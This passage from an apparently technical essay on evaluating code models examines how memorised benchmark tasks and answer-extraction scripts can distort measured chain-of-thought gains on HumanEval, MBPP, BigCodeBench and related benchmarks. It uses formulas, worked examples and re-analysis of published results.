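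This suggests narrow tuning. WizardCoder's training included *evol-instruct*, a collection of about 110,000 requests with responses written by language models. That data gives a model plenty of practice at writing code from a description, which is what HumanEval tests, but little at tracing programs by hand. WizardCoder could have improved at writing code without seeing any HumanEval tasks, so the comparison does not prove leakage. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model trained on 10,000 similar problems may solve the next one by habit, even if that exact problem is new.

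New tasks of the same kind provide a better test. Matton and colleagues commissioned 161 original Python problems and added *evol-instruct* to the training of Cohere's Command R. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on the new problems did not change. Many *evol-instruct* requests closely match HumanEval tasks, so leakage plausibly explains the difference. But the new problems are also harder, so practice on easy functions may have helped only with HumanEval. Rewritten HumanEval tasks of equal difficulty would separate the two explanations better, because general practice should raise scores on the rewrites too.

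### How memorised tasks shrink the gain

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the tasks and passes these under either prompt. On the remaining tasks, let d be its pass rate with direct prompting and c its pass rate with the reasoning instruction. Its two scores are then

$$\text{direct} = m + (1-m)d \qquad \text{with reasoning} = m + (1-m)c$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gain} = (1-m)(c-d)$$

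The measured gain is the gain on unseen tasks multiplied by the share of tasks that are unseen. This can create a false decline with scale if larger models have memorised more. In this invented example, reasoning adds 10 points on unseen tasks for both models:

| Model | m | Unseen tasks: direct → reasoning | Whole benchmark: direct → reasoning | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 30% → 40% | 37% → 46% | 9 points |
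| Large | 0.6 | 50% → 60% | 80% → 84% | 4 points |

A researcher who saw only the whole-benchmark scores would conclude that the larger model benefits less than half as much.

Real values of m are hard to obtain, but the StarCoderBase results allow a rough estimate. If, without memorisation, the 15.5-billion-parameter model would have passed seen and unseen MBPP tasks at the same rate, it must have memorised about 56% of the seen tasks to reach its 71.2% pass rate on them, or about 12% of the whole benchmark. Even if it had memorised every seen task it passed, the share would be only 15%. The same estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model is 10%. With m at 12% and 10%, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8.8 points in the larger model and 9.0 in the smaller, a negligible difference.

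The 60% in the invented example is therefore much higher than this audit supports. But StarCoderBase is an old base model, and later models trained on synthetic tasks may have memorised far more. Contamination also varies widely between models of similar size. On the MATH benchmark, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores of 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. It suggests that memorisation may explain why its reasoning methods brought only modest gains there. Comparing model families could thus show a false trend in either direction.

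Memorised tasks that pass under both prompts can shrink a measured gain or loss but can't turn one into the other, because the factor 1 − m in the formula is never negative. They can't explain, for example, why Jin and colleagues measured an average gain on Python that was slightly positive for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model and negative for the larger.

Reporting fixes and breaks separately would help here too. If reasoning fixes 15% of unseen tasks and breaks 5%, the rates across a benchmark with 60% memorised tasks (m = 0.6) will be 6% and 2%. The gain falls from 10 points to 4, but there are still three fixes for every break. McNemar's test uses only tasks whose outcome changes between prompts, so memorised tasks don't enter the calculation, but their presence leaves fewer tasks that could reveal an effect.

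CRUXEval's results for GPT-4 should be free of this problem, because Gu and colleagues tested the model in October 2023, before they published the benchmark. Execution prediction also seems harder to learn from near-copies. When they fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on about 140,000 examples, half of which used the benchmark's own functions with different inputs or outputs, its accuracy levelled off below 70%.

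### When reasoning affects recall

The derivation assumes that a memorised task passes under both prompts. If reasoning instead changes the pass rate on seen tasks by h, and the gain on unseen tasks is g, then

$$\text{measured gain} = (1-m)g + mh$$

where m is now the share of tasks that the model has seen, whether or not it always passes them. Contamination inflates the measured gain whenever h is larger than g. With m = 0.6 and g = 10 points, an h of 15 points gives a measured gain of 13. If reasoning disrupts recall and h is −10 points, the result is a loss of 2. In this more general case, contamination can reverse the sign.

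Reasoning might aid recall when a model has memorised a solution but fails to connect it with the task description. Riddell and colleagues give an example in which similar solutions appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data. The task was to add n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, but the model added every whole number below n. Restating the task first might have helped it recall the program from its training data. Reasoning may also aid recall on contest problems, since published solutions often explain the method before giving the code, and a model that explains first follows the same order.

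Copies of HumanEval usually have the code directly after the task description, the same order as in a direct prompt. Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model partial HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, and it still produced the exact official solution. Reasoning text would come between the prompt and the remembered code, and could lead the model to try a different approach that fails.

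The best evidence on how reasoning interacts with memorisation comes from mathematics. Lan and colleagues found that, without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18 points higher on the original MATH questions than on the same questions with the numbers changed, and DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 17 points higher. When the models could reason normally, their accuracy on the two sets was statistically indistinguishable. Reasoning must therefore have added roughly 17 or 18 points less on the questions the models had seen. On a newer set of questions that neither model could have trained on, changing the numbers made no significant difference.

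The same could happen in execution prediction, where the answer is also short. It is less clear for code writing, because a model that recalls a program still has to reproduce all of it correctly.

### Comparing gains on seen and unseen tasks

No study seems to have measured the chain-of-thought gain separately on seen and unseen coding tasks. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) come closest in *AlgoBench*, where they altered contest problems so that the original algorithm no longer works, for example by making the input much larger. With direct prompting, five older models averaged 85.1% on the original problems and 53.6% on the altered ones. Much of that drop reflects added difficulty, but memorisation seems to contribute. In 42.3% of the 400 failed GPT-4o programs they examined, the model had used the original algorithm.

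They tried the reasoning prompt only on the altered problems, so their results can't show whether the gain is smaller on the originals. Even the gain on the altered problems is uncertain. For the five older models, every score with reasoning is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that it comes from the study's 11 pilot problems. The direct scores listed beside them mostly come from a larger set, but another table gives direct scores that fit the 11 problems:

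| Model | Direct, as listed (%) | Direct, 11 problems (%) | With reasoning (%) | Gain as listed | Gain on 11 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 72.7 | 54.5 | +4.5 | −18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 72.7 | +16.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 63.6 | 54.5 | +9.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 45.5 | 81.8 | +37.5 | +36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 63.6 | −9.1 | −9.1 |
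| Average | 53.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 | +11.9 | 0.0 |

If the scores do come from the same 11 problems, the average gain disappears. The results for the two newest models are better evidence, because Song and colleagues gave them 52 problems under each prompt. GPT-5.4 gained 14.1 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 17.6. If a quarter of the results changed between prompts, the standard error would be about 7 points, so these gains are probably real, but their true sizes could be much smaller or larger.

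Altered problems also differ from new ones, because remembering the original can mislead the model. Reasoning could help it notice what has changed, which would make the gain larger than on a problem with no familiar version. The two newest models show little sign of this. The rate at which they reused the original algorithm fell from 19.2% to 18.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.8% to 9.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

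A more direct test would run both prompts on the original HumanEval or MBPP tasks and on rewrites of equal difficulty, then compare the gains. With one rewrite per task and 15% of results changing between prompts, the difference in gains would have to be large, roughly 8 points on HumanEval or 5 on MBPP, to be statistically significant. More rewrites per task would help only up to a point, because HumanEval has just 164 original tasks.

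## Audits of answer extraction: how the scoring script can create or erase a gain

Like contamination, the scoring script can distort a measured gain. It marks a correct program as a failure if it can't extract the program from the response. Reasoning text makes extraction failures more likely, so a prompt that asks for reasoning can lower a model's score without making its programs worse.

### From response to verdict

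The script first looks for code, which chat models usually put in fenced blocks that start and end with a line of three backticks. If a response has several blocks, the script has to choose one. It may then have to restore parts the model left out, such as import lines or the function signature, before it runs the tests.

Suppose a model reasons step by step about `longest_run`, the invented task of finding the longest run of equal neighbours in a list. It begins with a draft:

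```python
def longest_run(nums):
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        run = run + 1 if nums[i] == nums[i - 1] else 1
        best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

It then notes that an empty list has no runs, and writes a final version:

```python
def longest_run(nums):
    if not nums:
        return 0
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        run = run + 1 if nums[i] == nums[i - 1] else 1
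        best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

It ends with a usage example:

```python
print(longest_run([4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 2]))
```

Three simple extraction rules give three different results:

| Rule | What the script tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First block | The draft | Fails, because it returns 1 for an empty list |
| Last block | The usage example | Fails, because the function doesn't exist |
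| Longest valid program | The final version | Passes |

None of these rules is reliable. Taking the last block would have produced a pass if the model had left out the usage example. Taking the longest program would have selected the draft if the final version had been a two-line rewrite. Running all the blocks together would work here, because Python lets a later definition replace an earlier one, but a block of sample output could stop the program from running.

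Some scripts paste the benchmark's function signature and description in front of whatever they extract. If they extract the usage example instead of the solution, the function contains only a description. Python accepts this, but the function returns nothing, so the tests record a wrong answer. Anyone who read only the error log would think the model had misunderstood the task.

Direct prompting often produces a single code block, so all three rules extract the same code. Reasoning adds drafts, alternatives and examples, so the rules can select different blocks. A model that explains its steps may also put the imports in one block and the function in another, in which case any rule that keeps a single block breaks the program. If the response hits the length limit, it may not contain a final version.

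Let d and c be the shares of tasks for which the model writes a correct program under direct prompting and with the reasoning instruction. Let e_d and e_c be the shares of those programs that the script recovers intact. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = e_c\,c - e_d\,d$$

A low e_c can turn a small gain into a loss, as in the earlier example of a strong model, but extraction errors can also create a false gain. Suppose the model is right on 80% of tasks under both prompts, but the script handles the format of its direct responses badly. If the script recovers 85% of the correct direct programs and 97% of the correct programs with reasoning, the instruction appears to add 9.6 points to the pass rate.

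### What the common tools do

EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+, warns that a model's output may not compile because it includes prose or incomplete extra code. It provides a clean-up tool and accepts either a complete program or only the function body. An older release of EvalPlus cut responses off at certain end markers and deleted stray tokens. An adaptation of the tool by the developer didi (2024) instead parses the code and keeps only the imports and the definitions that the required function depends on, which would discard the usage example above. Two papers that report using EvalPlus may therefore have extracted programs by different rules.

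Some researchers combine several extraction rules. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of whether models can learn unfamiliar programming interfaces, the script removes the reasoning text and takes the longest valid block labelled as Python. If there is none, it tries blocks with other labels, then an unfinished block or a response without fences. A response with no usable code counts as empty. The script applies the same rules to every model and condition, which is good practice, but those rules can still fail to extract more programs under one prompt than under another.

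*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) calls the importance of this processing "often underestimated". The models it tests fill in a missing piece of a program, and its script removes lines from the end of the response until the rest fits the surrounding code.

Other tools try to prevent the problem through the prompt. When Meta had Code Llama write solutions for its own training data, the prompt asked for the program between opening and closing tags. The HumanEval prompt in EvalScope, another evaluation tool, includes the sentence "Your response should only contain the code for this function." If a researcher adds "Let's think step by step" to that prompt, the model receives contradictory instructions, and the measured gain depends partly on which one it follows.

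EleutherAI's evaluation harness is a widely used library of benchmarks. A copy of its *HumanEval* documentation recommends a variant for chat models that supplies the start of the response, so the model only has to complete a partly written piece of code. This makes extraction easier but leaves no room for reasoning before the program begins. A researcher who added the step-by-step instruction to this variant could find no gain for that reason alone. The same documentation records a June 2025 fix for "a bug in locating the code block", so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

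### Changing only the extractor

The cleanest audit applies several extraction rules to the same responses, so any difference in scores must come from the rules. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) did this for translation between programming languages. More than half of the successful translations by Mistral's Codestral had ordinary text around the code, and the model's measured accuracy was below 25% when the script only removed the code fences. A flexible method, which scored passages to tell code from prose and repaired missing fences, gave the highest accuracy for every model. The size of the improvement varied between models, so a poor extractor can change their ranking as well as their scores.

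A change in format can also look like a change in ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) counted a response as correct only if its unedited text ran and passed the tests. By this measure, GPT-4's score fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version had started putting its code inside Markdown fences, and its score rose once the researchers removed the text that wasn't code.

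In the same study, the position of the answer affected the chain-of-thought gain on a task outside programming, deciding whether numbers were prime. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before reasoning, so its recorded answer was wrong even when its reasoning ended with the right one. The chain-of-thought instruction lowered its accuracy from 50.5% to 49.6%. The June version usually reasoned first, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 76.2%. Scoring the conclusion at the end of each response might have recovered part of the March version's missing gain.

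Software updates have also changed scores. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, new parsing rules raised a score on the English part of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0% to 50%. Changes to both parsing and prompts raised Microsoft's Orca 2 from 0% to 42% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Neither benchmark involves writing code, and a score of zero is easy to recognise as a fault. An extractor that loses 5% of the programs is much harder to notice, but the loss is enough to hide most of the gains in the prompt comparisons.

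### CodeCoT and programs that don't run

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *CodeCoT*, argue that chain-of-thought prompting lowers HumanEval scores below those of direct prompting because it leads to syntax errors. Their method adds self-checking. The model writes tests along with its program, a script runs them, and the model receives any error message and tries again, up to five times. These are their pass@1 scores for ChatGPT, in per cent:

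| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| Few-shot, no reasoning | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 69.5 | 67.7 |
| Chain-of-thought with self-checking | 79.3 | 89.5 |

The scores contradict the argument, because chain-of-thought did better than both ChatGPT alone and the few-shot prompt without reasoning, although it beat the latter by only three HumanEval tasks. The paper cites other researchers' earlier work for the claim that reasoning lowers scores. It also didn't test the zero-shot instruction, since its chain-of-thought prompt includes a worked example.

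The evidence on errors is more useful. Among the HumanEval programs that failed after chain-of-thought prompting, 36% stopped with an error instead of returning a wrong answer. Converting the percentages into tasks shows what self-checking did:

| Result on HumanEval's 164 tasks | Chain-of-thought | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 114 | 130 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 32 | 33 |
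| Stops with some other error | 18 | 1 |

The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so almost all of the 16 extra passes seem to come from programs that previously didn't run. On MBPP, self-checking also cut wrong answers, from about 22% to 10% of tasks.

Huang and colleagues call all 18 of these failures syntax errors, but the category covers every failure except a wrong answer, including undefined names and missing imports. Some may have come from the model and others from the script. In the example they print, the closing quotation marks of the function's description come too early, so Python tries to run the examples in the description as code. The function's main loop is correct. The program would have passed without any self-checking if the script had kept only the function's body and restored the benchmark's own description.

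The table of errors covers only methods that use reasoning. If programs that didn't run also accounted for a third of the failures under direct prompting, reasoning would not be the cause. Checking this requires comparing the rate of such errors under each prompt, with the same extractor.

### Why GPT-3.5's baseline varies

GPT-3.5 shows how much published baselines for nominally the same model can differ. These are some of its HumanEval scores without reasoning:

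| Study | Version | Prompt | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues | March 2023 | Direct | 49.73 |
| Huang, Bu and Cui (2023), in *CodeCoT and Beyond* | March 2023 | One example | 52.44 |
| Huang and colleagues, *CodeCoT* | Not stated for this score | Model alone | 57.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, *CodeCoT and Beyond* | June 2023 | One example | 67.68 |
| Jin and colleagues | Not stated | Direct | 68.29 |

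*CodeCoT and Beyond*, an earlier version of the *CodeCoT* paper, gave the same one-example prompt to two releases of GPT-3.5. The score rose by 15.2 points from the March release to the June release, which is most of the 18.6-point range in the table. The prompt seems to matter less. For the March release, one example gave 52.44%, and three examples gave 52.47% in the experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, both less than 3 points above their direct score. Jin and colleagues report 68.29%, one task away from the June result, as we might expect if they used that release or a later one.

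It is less clear how much of the 15 points reflects better programming. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-3.5 made more formatting mistakes in code in June than in March. A script that couldn't handle those mistakes would have given the June release a lower score, so presumably either the script in *CodeCoT and Beyond* could handle them or the worked example kept the formatting consistent. None of these studies scored the same GPT-3.5 responses with two extractors, so it is unknown how much of the spread comes from extraction.

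Jin and colleagues' own scores vary almost as much. GPT-3.5 solved 68.29% of HumanEval with direct prompting but 48.75% of the Python tasks in HumanEval-XL. If those 80 tasks are a subset of the original 164, they would have to include at least 41 of the 52 that GPT-3.5 failed. This is possible, but differences in the prompt or the scoring seem at least as likely to explain the gap.

The gain also depends on the baseline. *CodeCoT and Beyond* reports that few-shot chain-of-thought added 12.8 points to the March release of GPT-3.5 but only 1.8 points to the June release. The gain shrank because the baseline rose more between releases than the score with reasoning, which rose by 4.3 points. A reader who compared one paper's March result with another's June result might attribute the difference in gain to capability, but it could also come from answer format.

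Tables that combine results from several papers can mix model versions. The *CodeCoT* table lists structured chain-of-thought prompting at 60.6% on HumanEval and 47.0% on MBPP, the same scores that Li, Li and colleagues published for the March release of GPT-3.5. *CodeCoT and Beyond* had reached its best GPT-3.5 score, 79.27%, with the June release. Some of CodeCoT's apparent lead over structured prompting may therefore come from a newer model.

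### What happened to Qwen3-Coder

The largest losses in Jin and colleagues' comparison may also come from extraction. With the step-by-step instruction, both Qwen3-Coder models fell from 31.76% (47 tasks) to 14.19% (21 tasks) on BigCodeBench, and both scored 85.98% on HumanEval.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) confirms that BigCodeBench's hard subset has 148 tasks, which fits these percentages. The baseline of 47 looks sound, because a Qwen3-Coder model of unstated size solved 46 tasks on the same subset in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025). The six models in that study solved between 34 and 47 tasks, so a score of 21 is far below the weakest. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller and older model, solved 22 tasks with the same instruction.

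The identical scores are some evidence of an extraction failure, but weaker than they appear. If two equally good models disagree on 20 tasks, there is about an 18% chance that each solves exactly 10 of them and their scores tie. The direct scores on BigCodeBench are also identical, and a script that fails on reasoning text can't explain that. A copying error could explain both ties on BigCodeBench, and the paper's swapped averages show that its tables contain at least one mistake. The identical scores would be stronger evidence if both models had failed the same tasks with the same errors.

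Any extraction fault would have to affect some benchmarks much more than others. If the instruction left the quality of the programs unchanged, the script recovered only 45% of the correct ones on BigCodeBench, compared with 92% or 93% on HumanEval. On MBPP, the smaller model's score rose. Lost import lines could cause this pattern, because BigCodeBench programs depend heavily on libraries, while most HumanEval functions need few or none. A length limit could also cause it, because BigCodeBench programs are longer. The fault would also have to depend on how Qwen3-Coder writes its responses, because GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B all gained slightly on BigCodeBench. The two Qwen3-Coder models are from the same family, so they probably format their responses similarly.

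Jin and colleagues blame poor reasoning instead. They write that when they inspected responses manually, they often found spurious logic or reasoning that narrowed the problem too far, but they don't give counts or say which models' responses they read. Their explanation is plausible, because GPT-5-Mini's structured plans also lowered the two Qwen3-Coder models' BigCodeBench scores, to 33 and 38 tasks, and GPT-5's from 43 to 36. The main evidence against it is that both models gained from the same instruction on HumanEval-XL.

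Sensible reasoning could also lead to failures on this benchmark. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many of its task descriptions leave out details that the hidden tests require. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 followed a networking convention, skipped two reserved addresses and failed, while Llama-3.3-70B took the description literally and passed. A model that reasons for longer may make more such assumptions.

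The responses themselves would settle the question. Jin and colleagues don't describe their extraction rule, and they offer their data only on request. For each model, at least 26 tasks passed with direct prompting and failed with the instruction. Someone could read those responses, cut out each final program by hand and run the tests again:

| What the response shows | Likely cause of the failure |
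|---|---|
| The program passes once a person extracts it | The extraction script |
| The text stops before the program is complete | The length limit |
| The program follows a mistaken step in the reasoning | Poor reasoning |
| The program makes a reasonable choice that the tests reject | An unclear task description |

If hand extraction brought the scores back to about 47, the script would have caused the loss, which would then not be evidence about reasoning. If the scores stayed near 21, the script would not explain the loss, and the remaining question would be whether the reasoning or the task descriptions caused it.

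This check is possible only if researchers keep the full responses, as *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) did when it extracted programs and submitted them to LeetCode's official judge. Without those responses, researchers could rerun the models and request only the code in a second call, much as Kojima and colleagues did to obtain their final answers. But the second call also gives the model a chance to correct its program, so a higher score would not by itself prove that the original script was at fault.
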